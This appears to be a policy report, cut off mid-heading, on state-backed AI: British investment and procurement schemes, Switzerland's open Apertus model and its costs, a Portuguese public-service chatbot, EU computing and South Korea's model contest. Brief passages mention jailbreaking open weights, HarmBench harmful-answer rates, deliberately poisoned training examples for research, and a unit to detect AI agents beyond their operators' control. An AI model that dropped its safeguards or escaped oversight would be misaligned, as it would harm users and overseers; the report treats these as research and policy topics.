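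In November 2026, Sovereign AI and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a second state fund that backs national security technology, invested in Agon, a British company that makes autonomous defence systems (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026)).

A government shareholding will not necessarily keep a company British. Sovereign AI cites DeepMind and the chip designer Arm as national successes, but Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and the Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016. A small shareholder usually cannot stop a sale and may make a large profit from it. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers a stronger tool by letting them block takeovers that threaten national security.

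The fund also needs good rules on conflicts of interest. Its chair, James Wise, was a venture capitalist at Balderton when the government appointed him. His experience gives him useful knowledge of the market, but it also means he may know or have backed companies that apply. Ian Hogarth publicly agreed to sell his relevant holdings before he led the 2023 taskforce. *From investment to sovereignty*, the unit's account of how it invests, does not mention conflicts of interest. The unit should at least publish its leaders' interests and record when they withdraw from a decision.

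A second conflict of interest comes from the unit's design, whoever leads it. It buys shares in companies, hands out computing time and runs a procurement scheme. If the unit owns part of a company that bids for a contract, a win for that company will raise the value of the unit's stake. Outside assessors reduce this risk if they can overrule the unit's staff.

### How the procurement scheme works

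The procurement scheme starts with a problem a department wants to solve. On 31 August 2026 the UK government opened four competitions, described in its *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

| Competition | Public partner | What companies should develop |
|---|---|---|
| NHS productivity | Department of Health and Social Care | Systems that automate routine work, coordinate care and support decisions |
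| Defence | Ministry of Defence | Secure ways to connect data and AI models, including in places with no network |
| Computing efficiency | Business and science department, with a laboratory funded by ARIA, the state's agency for high-risk research | Hardware or software that gets more work out of public computers |
| Safe use of AI agents | National Cyber Security Centre | Ways to assess and reduce the risks of a particular agent in a particular job |

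Start-ups and other small or medium-sized companies registered in the UK can then apply. They do not need a minimum turnover or a minimum level of assets or cash, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). Such requirements protect buyers from suppliers that may go bankrupt, but they also exclude new companies. A firm with a turnover of £400,000 could not win a £2 million contract if the buyer required a turnover of £4 million. Sovereign AI, the department and independent experts judge the bids.

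Winners receive between £250,000 and £10 million, and Sovereign AI expects most contracts to be worth £1 million to £3 million. It may pay some of the money up front if a company would otherwise run out of cash. Each winner then builds a demonstrator, a working but unfinished product that users can test in real conditions.

The company keeps the intellectual property. When the government consulted businesses in April 2026, it proposed to keep a right to use whatever a company created during the project, but not what the company had already made, and to take no share of the profits (Stotles' *Request for Information*). For example, if a firm working on a hospital project added a tool that predicts missed appointments to its existing scheduling software, the NHS could keep using the tool but might have to buy the underlying software.

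Letting companies keep their inventions is sensible because few investors would back a start-up that had signed them away. It also lets companies sell to other customers, who help to pay for later versions. But once a demonstrator works, the department has only one firm to buy it from, which weakens its bargaining position. A department could protect itself by agreeing a maximum price for the full product before the project starts, while it can still choose another bidder.

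The scheme pays for work before wider deployment, so a department that likes a demonstrator will still have to find money for the full system and probably hold another competition. An advance market commitment avoids this problem because the buyer promises the order at the start. It suits chips, because engineers can specify their performance in advance, but would be harder to use for a tool that coordinates patients' care.

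The competition on AI agents could also help to set standards. Its public partner, the National Cyber Security Centre, co-wrote the British code that became EN 304 223. The organisers prefer tools that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software. If a winning tool checked agents against EN 304 223, other departments could use it to compare suppliers, and it might then spread as Inspect did.

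### Arondite: changing models without changing systems

The first defence contract, worth £3.1 million, went to Arondite, a company founded by a former army officer and an engineer. Its software platform, Cobalt, coordinates military missions. The new project, Sovereign Harness, will let the armed forces change the AI models in their systems without replacing the systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

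A shared layer of software between applications and models can reduce the number of connections programmers have to build and maintain. If five military applications each need to use any of four models, programmers may have to build 20 connections. With a shared layer they need only nine, one for each application and one for each model. The layer also makes it easier to leave a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws a model.

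The Ministry of Defence would still have to test each replacement model before soldiers relied on it, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. Part of the dependence would also shift to Arondite, since the Royal Navy, UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use Cobalt. The competition asked for open and modular designs, and the ministry could insist that Arondite publish its software's interfaces so that a rival could replace Arondite too.

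Arondite is a slightly odd first winner for a scheme meant to help companies without a track record, because it already had military customers. On 12 November the Navy had agreed another deal with it worth several million pounds (Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026)). Choosing a known supplier probably improves the chance that soldiers will use the result, but it does not yet show that the scheme can bring in newcomers.

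### Doubleword: open models at half the price

Doubleword, founded in 2021 by researchers from University College London and Oxford, won an 18-month, £2 million contract to run open-weight models for the government on British infrastructure. It will try to halve the cost of each token (a word or part of a word) that the models produce. Doubleword calls the project His Majesty's Token Service and will test it first on the AI Research Resource (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*).

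Software can reduce the cost without new chips. When a model produces text, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. If the chip processes 50 requests together, it can fetch the weights once for all of them, although some users may wait longer for an answer.

Doubleword had already tripled the efficiency of running models on Isambard-AI through software alone. If that gain were fully reflected in the price, the cost per token would fall by two thirds, more than the contract's target of half. The target may be measured from a cost that already includes this gain, or it may cover expenses that better software does not reduce. The government should publish the starting cost, because without it nobody can tell whether a 50% cut is an achievement.

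The contract could pay for itself with modest use. At half the price, departments would recover the £2 million after using the service for work that would previously have cost £4 million.

It should also give the state a working alternative to foreign services, a need that became obvious in June 2026, when a US order led to the withdrawal of two leading models. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* then argued that if Britain rents AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". Nobody abroad could switch off an open-weight model running on Isambard-AI. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, interviewed by SC Media UK, called this "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty", since the most capable models would still belong to foreign companies.

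Doubleword will help the government test open models against closed ones hosted overseas, using real government work and measuring quality, cost, speed and energy use. This comparison may be the most useful result, because departments badly need it to decide when an open model is good enough. But Doubleword makes its money by running open models, so someone else should choose the tasks and mark the answers. The AI Security Institute has the staff and software to do it.

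### Why £100 million became £180 million

The two contracts total £5.1 million, less than 3% of the scheme's budget. The government proposed £80 million for the scheme in April 2026 and launched the competitions with £100 million in August. By the end of November, Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* gave the budget as up to £180 million.

The Budget of 28 October accounts for most of the last increase. It gave the scheme another £60 million, as Ingham (2026) had reported two days earlier in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*. That brings the total to £160 million, and the source of the other £20 million is unclear. There is a similar gap in the investment fund's figures. The Budget added £60 million to the fund's original £500 million, but its website advertises more than £600 million.

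Both increases were part of a larger package that the Treasury announced on 24 October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Together with further measures on Budget day, the package came to more than £700 million, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

| Purpose | New money |
|---|---|
| Biological security, including a new AI laboratory | £165 million |
| Cyber defence | £154 million |
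| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Sovereign AI fund | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £60 million |
| Unit to detect and respond to AI agents outside their operators' control | £40 million |
| Local AI partnerships | £30 million |
| Academy for chip designers | £18 million |

Protection against AI and other threats received about £480 million of this, roughly three and a half times as much as the fund, the procurement scheme and the chip academy combined. These priorities seem reasonable, since private investors will fund a promising chip company but few will fund monitoring for new diseases. The AI Security Institute's new funding is especially large compared with the roughly £66 million a year it received before.

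Two days before the Budget, Koopman (2026) reported in *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* that some in industry had warned Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign companies without a broader plan for sovereignty.

### What the agreements with large AI companies require

The British government also has agreements with the companies it wants to depend on less. It signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July, and announced a partnership with Google DeepMind in December. These cover areas such as trying AI in public services, sharing security information and expanding research in Britain. According to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, Britain gets foreign investment through these partnerships in return for using American technology in the public sector.

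Under its terms, the OpenAI memorandum is voluntary, is not legally binding and does not affect future procurement, so OpenAI can cancel an investment and the government can buy from someone else. Anthropic's memorandum did not prevent it from leaving the AI Security Institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

Such agreements can still influence what the state buys. A company that spends a year discussing public services with officials learns what they need and how they make decisions. In January 2026, eleven months after signing its memorandum, Anthropic announced that the government had chosen it to help build an assistant for job-seekers on GOV.UK. Anthropic may well have been the best choice, but a small British firm without a memorandum would have found it hard to learn as much about the job before bidding.

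Gifts may have a larger effect than memorandums. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million of support, mostly described as prepaid credits for using their models. This is more than the whole procurement scheme and about 40 times the value of its first two contracts. The companies set the price of the credits, so the gift probably costs them less than £200 million. The credits also make lock-in likely, since the lab's scientists will build their tools around the two companies' models.

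The lab should still accept the offer, because work on detecting new diseases is urgent and the models are among the best available. It could limit its dependence by also running its main tasks regularly on an open-weight model. Narayan, the AI minister, said in the same Treasury announcement that Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas", which still allows for substantial reliance on it.

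Ordinary contracts, unlike memoranda, bind both sides, so a department can demand the service it paid for. Some are also much larger than anything Sovereign AI has awarded. In November 2023 NHS England gave a group led by Palantir, an American data company, a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years for a system that brings together hospital data. The planned £250 million cloud contract for the AI Research Resource is also bigger than the procurement scheme.

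### Government's record as a buyer

Before this scheme began, auditors and MPs had doubts about the state's ability to buy and use AI. In March 2024 the National Audit Office reported that, in a survey of 87 public bodies, 37% were already using AI and 70% described a lack of skills as a barrier.

A year later the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, reported that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were out of date in 2024, and that 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems had no funding for repairs. About half of the digital jobs the civil service advertised that year went unfilled. These more basic problems matter for the Sovereign AI contracts because a demonstrator may work well on a clean sample of data and then fail when a hospital connects it to a 20-year-old records system.

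The committee also found that government had no systematic way to learn from its AI pilots and few examples of AI in large-scale use. It worried that a few large suppliers would dominate the market. The procurement scheme addresses this concern by paying small firms, but the result is more pilots. Unless departments also set aside money and staff to adopt the successful ones, the scheme will add to the pilots that government already struggles to use.

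The scheme is also small compared with normal government purchasing. The National Audit Office estimated in January 2025 that the government spent at least £14 billion a year with digital suppliers, and found that it had too few people who understood both technology and contracts. The full £180 million, spread over several years, is about 1.3% of one year's spending. The scheme could have wider influence if larger buyers copied its methods, especially removing turnover tests for small contracts and requiring systems to work with more than one model.

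MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee have since warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology, and asked the government for a strategy on sovereign AI. Such a strategy needs capable buyers as much as it needs chips. Officials who cannot test a foreign model properly will not be able to tell whether a British replacement is good enough, and buying British without that skill could leave public services with worse tools and the same dependence. Two years after each demonstrator, Parliament could ask whether a department bought the finished product with its own money.

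## Apertus: what it costs a state to build an open model

Switzerland has used a public supercomputer to train a large general-purpose language model from scratch and give it away, which the British government has so far left to others. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and named it Apertus, Latin for "open". They also published enough detail for outsiders to estimate its cost.

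### The computer came first

The project began because Switzerland had a new publicly funded supercomputer, Alps. According to Lu and colleagues, the universities wanted to find out whether Alps could handle AI training on this scale, and to show that a developer could respect the rights of data owners and still produce a useful model.

Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI in Bristol. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training the larger model on 2,048 to 4,096 of them for several months. Progress was erratic at first, and engineers traced the trouble to slow storage, a faulty chip driver and a Linux bug that crashed whole machines. The team also tried lower-precision arithmetic, which made training 26% faster, but switched back when the model's errors rose sharply after about 300 billion tokens.

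Apertus is more fully open source than most downloadable models. Besides the weights, the team published the training code, the tests, copies of the model saved during training, and the scripts to rebuild the training data. The licence allows commercial use.

### Rules for the training data

The Apertus team used only openly available material, mostly web pages collected between 2013 and 2024. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell automated collectors to stay away. Developers who respect these files usually check them only at the time of collection, so a newspaper that objected in 2024 could not withdraw pages collected in 2019. The team applied the instructions in force in January 2025 to pages from every earlier year. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

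The team checked robots.txt files only for the million English sites and the million non-English sites that supplied the most text. If a site had no readable file, the team treated its pages as usable, even if the owner had never heard of robots.txt. Software also replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but it did not look for names or home addresses.

The team left about 2% of the tokens out of the calculation that teaches the model to predict the next token, so that it would not reproduce its training text word for word. They tested this by planting passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. When given the start of a planted passage, the model reproduced no more of the rest than it did for books that were not in the training data. That should reassure publishers, who often complain that models repeat their work verbatim.

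The training data contained 1,811 languages, though the web has very little text in most of them. About 40% of the data was not in English. The team used examples in 149 languages to teach the model to hold conversations, and tested it in 94.

The Apertus team also wrote a charter of 11 principles for the model's behaviour and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about them. Among those with an opinion, agreement averaged 97%, though few people would object to principles such as preventing harm. To apply the charter to controversial subjects, the team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score possible answers against it. Even a state that trains its own model from scratch may therefore rely on a foreign one for part of the work.

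### Test results at release

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other fully open models, including OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and with open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.3. Meta has not published Llama 3.3's training data.

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
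| School mathematics | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 |
| Programming, best of ten attempts | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 |

Llama beat Apertus in all six tests, including the one on Switzerland. Apertus did better than Llama in Romansh, the smallest of the four national languages. On a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a human translation, Apertus scored 44.7 from standard Romansh into German, against 35.6 for Llama. Both models translated poorly from German into Romansh. Apertus scored 15.2 and Llama 11.9 when translating into Sursilvan, one of the regional varieties.

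To explain the gap, the Swiss team points to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards good answers. Most of the rival models had been trained this way and Apertus had not. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore gives another reason, which is that a truly open developer has to do without some data, and this weakens the model. A shortage of computing does not explain the gap. Lu and colleagues put Llama 3.3's training at about 7 million GPU-hours, not much more than the 6 million for Apertus.

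### The price of a training run

A rule of thumb gives the number of operations needed to train a model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Each weight takes part in about six operations per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model reads the token, and about four more happen when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weight. For Apertus, 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The team's more detailed count was 6.74 × 10^24.

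At 6 million GPU-hours, the run averaged about 310 trillion useful operations a second per chip. It would cost $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to estimate the cost of training its V3 model.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but took fewer than half as many GPU-hours to train as Apertus. It uses only 37 billion of those weights for each token, so the same formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about half the figure for Apertus. The Swiss team looked into this kind of design but thought it too risky for a first attempt. Their choice may have doubled the cost of training, though a failed run would have cost more.

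The $12 million is also the lowest of several reasonable estimates.

| Computing included | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main run, as reported | 6 million | $12 million |
| Main run with overheads, at 90 days on 4,096 chips | 8.8 million | $17.7 million |
| All development, at 1.2 to 4 times the reported run | 7.2 to 24 million | $14 million to $48 million |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe 6 million GPU-hours as an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and the slow early weeks. They think 90 days on 4,096 GPUs is realistic for a team whose system already works. The last row uses Epoch AI's range for the trial runs before the final one.

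Other costs do not appear in the table at all:

- The technical report lists 102 people, including advisers. If the 20 leads and core members cost $150,000 each, they would add $3 million a year.
- The web pages were free, but Lu and colleagues say that filtering them, and deciding on the rules for doing so, took a great deal of work. A developer that licensed books or newspapers would also have to pay for those.
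- After the main run, developers still have to teach a model to follow instructions, and then to update it.
- Serving users adds a bill that grows with the model's popularity.

Switzerland already owned the Alps supercomputer, so it did not pay $2 an hour. It instead gave up other research that could have run on those chips. Six million GPU-hours would occupy the whole of Alps for 23 days. Ibrahim reports that Apertus takes a significant share of the country's public computing, and that Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the model's user community, accepts that people disagree about the allocation.

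### What £100 million would and would not buy

At $1.30 to the pound, the £100 million that Britain gave its taskforce in 2023 is worth $130 million. That would pay for ten runs at $12 million each, or seven with overheads. With trial runs included, it would pay for the computing for two to nine complete projects, but leave nothing for salaries. The taskforce could therefore have afforded to build a model like Apertus, although chips were scarcer in 2023 and would probably have cost more.

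Switzerland could not afford a place at the frontier. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together they could spend $740 billion, and at that rate they would spend $130 million in about an hour and a half. Not all of it is for AI, but the difference is too large for that to matter. Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus for its clients, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

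In the CSCS (2026) announcement of a new version, Imanol Schlag, one of the team's leaders, said Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A state that accepts this aim still has to replace its model regularly. Lu and colleagues advise governments to plan for upgrades from the start and to decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as a widening gap with commercial models or a change in a supplier's prices. If a state released a new model every year and each took $30 million of computing, £100 million would last a little over four years.

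Updating an existing model is much cheaper. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, was made by training the first version further. The 70-billion-weight model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. By the same formula, that is 8.4 × 10^23 operations, which would cost roughly $1.6 million. The update added image reading, experimental speech processing and an optional mode in which the model reasons before answering. But such an update mostly keeps the original design, so it would not bring the savings that DeepSeek got from using only some of its model's weights at a time. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

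### Who uses Apertus

Funding a model does not guarantee that people will use it, either. Lu and colleagues expect government models to have trouble displacing companies in markets such as programming, where a few providers dominate and people are used to their products. They suggest that governments look for uses where public trust, local knowledge or accountability matters more.

The best-documented users of Apertus fit that advice. The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents. The migration office benefits most, because its files are sensitive and come in many languages. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs the model on its own equipment to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament. Researchers at EPFL have built medical models on it, and AI Singapore has adapted it for Southeast Asian languages.

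By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but Lavrovsky knew of only about 70 outside deployments. The deployment count is more informative, because one organisation can download the model many times. Some deployments will be missing from his count because users did not tell him about them.

Liip, a Zurich digital agency, had not used Apertus for any client, but it tested the model in ZüriCityGPT, a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 was more useful than the first version and more likely to indicate when it lacked information. It still trailed commercial models on Liip's most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* reports that the public version of the service runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model from the American company OpenAI. On Liip's evidence, this model serves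 residents better than the free Swiss one would.

The Swiss team lacks the extensive record of user complaints that commercial developers have. In September 2026 it agreed to receive feedback that users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, choose to share (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), in the Swiss media magazine *Persönlich*, reported that Apertus had already become much better at translating into Romansh, partly thanks to a translation system from the Romansh speakers' organisation.

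### A public service on ten chips

Many public services do not need a national model. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes et al., 2026) compares two chatbots that answer questions about Portugal's public services. One is the official assistant on the government website gov.pt, which covers more than 2,300 services and relies on a large technology company. The researchers built the other at the University of Lisbon with the agency that runs gov.pt, and ran it on their own hardware.

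The chatbot uses Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training in Portuguese, compressed to 4 bits per weight to run in about 48 gigabytes of chip memory. When someone asks a question, the software finds up to ten relevant page titles, and the model uses them to decide whether the question is about public services. If it is, the software fetches up to three pages and the model writes an answer from them.

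The researchers wrote 146 questions, 21 of which the website could not answer, and then made a wordier version of each. For example, "How to communicate an archaeological finding?" became a story about someone who finds old objects on a walk. Another model, Llama 3.3, compared each reply with the correct one and scored it from 0 to 5.

| System | Short questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieved pages | 4.14 | 3.97 |
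| Official gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieved pages | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local system did about as well as the official one, and much of its success came from looking up the right pages. But it was slow. On a machine with ten Nvidia L40 chips and 100 simultaneous users, 95% of requests for 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) finished within 30 seconds. With 500 users, that limit rose to 89 seconds. The smaller model's times were 1.5 and 15 seconds respectively, but its answers were much worse.

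The scoring may have favoured the local system. The researchers had built Gervásio from Llama 3.3 and also used Llama 3.3 as the judge, so the judge may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. No people graded the answers as a check. The local chatbot also rejected 6% of the questions it should have answered, because it misclassified them as unrelated to public services.

The paper gives no total cost, despite its title. If each chip rented for $1 an hour, ten would cost about $88,000 a year, so a national agency could probably afford at least the hardware. Staff to keep the pages current and check the answers would cost more. New York City spent over $600,000 on a legal chatbot, according to Lu and colleagues, and shut it down because its advice was unreliable.

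The experiment is good evidence for adapting an existing model and running it locally. It is little evidence for building another Apertus, because the Lisbon team started from a model whose training Meta had already paid for. The case for a publicly funded base model would be much stronger if companies stopped publishing theirs.

### Europe's shared computers

The European Union has tried to spread the cost across countries. OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, brings together about 20 universities, companies and computing centres to build open models for European languages. Its budget is €37.4 million over three years. An equal split would give each partner about €620,000 a year, enough for a small team. The computing comes mainly from EuroHPC, a partnership through which the EU and European countries jointly buy supercomputers.

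Critics say that Europe spreads its public computing too thinly. Governments like to have their own sites, and by October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 "AI factories", which give companies and researchers computing time and technical help. Large training runs are hard to divide between distant sites because the chips have to exchange results after every step, so ten centres with 1,000 free chips each cannot easily do the work of one with 10,000.

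The test results for Apertus partly support the critics. Salamandra (Spain), Teuken (Germany) and Minerva (Italy), open models with about 7 billion weights each, averaged 52.0, 48.9 and 40.8 on tests of knowledge and common sense, against 63.4 for the larger Apertus. But Apertus scored only 30.8 in competition mathematics, against 38.0 for EuroLLM, a European model with 22 billion weights, so its bigger training run did not make up for weaker training methods.

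In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to help build up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. One such site could supply in 60 hours the 6 million GPU-hours that Apertus needed. Choosing the sites will be politically difficult, since by June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states.

Sharing computing time among many users does have advantages. Most researchers need only a few dozen chips, and a hospital studying scans should not have to wait months for a language model to finish training. Switzerland accommodated both smaller projects and model training on one machine by reserving part of Alps for Apertus and leaving the rest to other users. EuroHPC could do something similar by reserving one large computer for a few long training runs and sharing out the others as it does now.

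### The case for publishing everything

Apertus is more useful for safety research than one would expect from its test scores, because its training data and intermediate versions are open as well as its weights. If a model with only open weights repeats a false claim about a vaccine, a researcher can study its answers and its weights. With Apertus, she can also search the training data for it and compare copies of the model saved before and after training on documents containing the claim.

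To support this kind of work, the team planted the passages from old books in the training data, along with a small number of artificial examples for research on data poisoning, an attack that the European security standard EN 304 223 is meant to guard against. A company is unlikely to add even a few poisoned examples to its own training data for other people's research.

Outsiders can also check the developers' promises without needing their permission, whereas the AI Security Institute needs a developer's permission to check a closed model. A publisher can find out whether the developers respected its instructions, and a citizen can read the charter. However, Apertus is a weak model, which limits what researchers can learn from it. They can use it to study how models memorise text or pick up bias, but it is a poor subject for studying whether a much more capable model would deceive its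 operators.

Anyone can use the results free of charge, which is the usual argument for a public subsidy. One objection is that Swiss taxpayers are helping foreign companies. Lu and colleagues add that a country that publishes its training data gives up any advantage the data gave it. Another objection is that someone else already does this work. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion weights, in about 1.4 million GPU-hours for roughly $2.75 million. A small country could pay for good data and tests in its own languages and offer them to such a project. This would be better value if open research were the only aim, but the country would not gain engineers who have trained a large model themselves.

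### Weights that nobody can recall

The more serious objection is that a state cannot take back weights it has released. The Apertus team accepts that users can train away the model's safeguards, so it did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks and left protective filters to whoever runs a service with it. On HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, the 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 31.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for Llama 3.3 and 8.0% for EuroLLM.

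Hernández-Cano and colleagues argue that protection therefore has to start with the training data. That is right in principle, but their filters removed abusive text, some personal details and pages whose owners had objected, and none was designed to remove a chemistry paper that could help someone make a weapon. The team did question the finished model by hand about weapons and other dangerous subjects, and found nothing it thought should delay the release.

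Releasing Apertus was probably the right decision, because criminals could already download stronger models from Meta or Alibaba, so it added little to the danger. But this argument depends on the model being behind, and the case for publishing the weights would weaken as a state caught up. A public model that overtook the best Chinese open-weight models, which are already only months behind the closed frontier in hacking, would give attackers capabilities they couldn't already get.

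A government could publish the data, code and test results of such a model but withhold the weights. Anyone who wanted a copy would then have to spend millions of dollars repeating the training, which would stop most criminals but not another state. Either way, the government should decide before training starts who can block a release and which test results would justify doing so, because officials who have spent tens of millions on a model they promised to give away will find it hard to withhold it.

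## South Korea's contest to choose national foundation models

South Korea has made companies compete for public chips, data and research money, whereas Switzerland gave its public computing to one group of universities. The rounds are about six months apart, and each removes at least one team. This is meant to keep the state from backing the wrong firm for long, the usual worry about industrial policy. By early October 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT had finished two of three rounds and was planning a second programme with about ten times the money.

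### What the teams received

The government launched the project in June 2025. Fifteen consortia applied, and on 4 August the ministry chose five. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, part of the company behind the country's main web portal; LG AI Research; SK Telecom; NC AI, an offshoot of a games company; and the start-up Upstage. The Korea Times (2025), in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, put their combined support at 200 billion won, or roughly $150 million. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* lists what they were offered:

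- **Chips:** 512 Nvidia B200s, or 1,024 of the older H100s, for Upstage, NC AI and LG.
- **Data:** 10 billion won of jointly purchased datasets, 20 billion won of broadcast video, and 2.8 billion won for each team to prepare its own data.
- **Staff:** pay and research costs for specialists recruited from abroad. Only Upstage asked for this.

SK Telecom and Naver got no chips at first because they had won a separate tender to rent chips to the government for the project. They were therefore both contestants and paid suppliers.

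The ministry planned to pick two winners at the end of 2026 and support them through 2027. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) estimates the total budget at about $350 million.

The models were supposed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading models abroad. This target rose as foreign models improved, and it varied between teams because each chose which foreign model to aim at. After the first round, Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said that some teams, including LG, had reached 100% or more of their chosen targets, but that a gap remained between Korean models and the frontier.

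### Round one and the meaning of "from scratch"

The ministry's notice defined an independent model as one that Koreans had developed themselves from design through pre-training. A fine-tuned foreign model did not count. On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the first results, Seok-hyun Ko, who runs the start-up Psionic AI, claimed that Upstage had broken this rule by deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, his evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale signals inside a model.

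That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Developers usually set these numbers to 1 before training, and they tend to stay positive, so unrelated models can have similar ones. Suppose Ko used cosine similarity, a common way to compare two lists of numbers. For two unrelated lists with the same average, whose entries typically differ from it by a fraction v, the expected similarity is about

1 / (1 + v²)

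If v is 18%, the result is 96.8%. A fair test would have compared Solar with several models that nobody suspected of being related to it.

Upstage showed its training records at a public session in Seoul the next day, and Ko apologised. Training records are much better evidence because they can show a model improving from a random start. Upstage had reused some open-source code for running the model, and it corrected the licence notice. SK Telecom faced a similar complaint about code resembling DeepSeek's and replied that it used the code only to run its finished model.

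Naver had reused weights as well as code. Its model used encoders, smaller networks that turn images and sound into numbers the language model can process. Naver acknowledged taking the vision encoder, including its weights, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL 32B, according to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*.

The ministry applied three tests of independence, according to Digital Today. The technical test allowed a team to use open-source designs but required it to reset the weights and do the training itself. The policy test required the team to be able to develop and control the model in any situation, without outside interference. The ethical test concerned licences and credit for other people's work. In a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Ryu told reporters that Naver had failed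 because it used the outside encoders' weights "as-is", without training them further. Upstage and SK Telecom passed because their only faults were in how they credited sources.

Naver replied that it had encoders of its own, but the evaluation was already over. Kan and colleagues say the government had not made clear beforehand what teams could reuse, while Ryu said Naver had never asked. A company with that much at stake should have asked, but the ministry wrote the rules and promised more specific ones only after disqualifying a team.

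The decision is easier to defend if the project's purpose is to teach Korean engineers how to train models. Ryu objected to teams "free-riding on someone else's training experience", and an engineer who plugs in a finished encoder misses that experience. The decision is less convincing as a test of control. A hospital that has downloaded Naver's model can keep running it whatever Alibaba does, although it cannot inspect the data the encoder was trained on. All the teams that took government chips trained on Nvidia's, and Korea has no guarantee of getting more of them, but the ministry did not penalize any team for that dependence.

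A model can be trained independently but rely on foreign hardware, or the reverse, and a single pass mark doesn't show which. After the dispute, the ministry said it would score teams by how much of the training they had done themselves. That is an improvement, though a department buying a model for military use would still want a separate list of the parts a foreign supplier could withdraw.

The first round was scored out of 100 points, with 40 for benchmarks, 35 from ten outside experts and 25 from 49 professional users. LG came first with 90.2 points (33.6, 31.6 and 25 respectively). NC AI was eliminated because of its low scores. Only one team was due to be dropped, so after Naver was also disqualified, the ministry invited new applicants to fill the open place.

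The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports that Naver, NC AI and Kakao said they would not try again. Motif Technologies, a start-up the ministry had turned down in August 2025, narrowly beat another start-up, Trillion Labs, to the place. Motif received 768 B200 chips.

### The best benchmark score goes out

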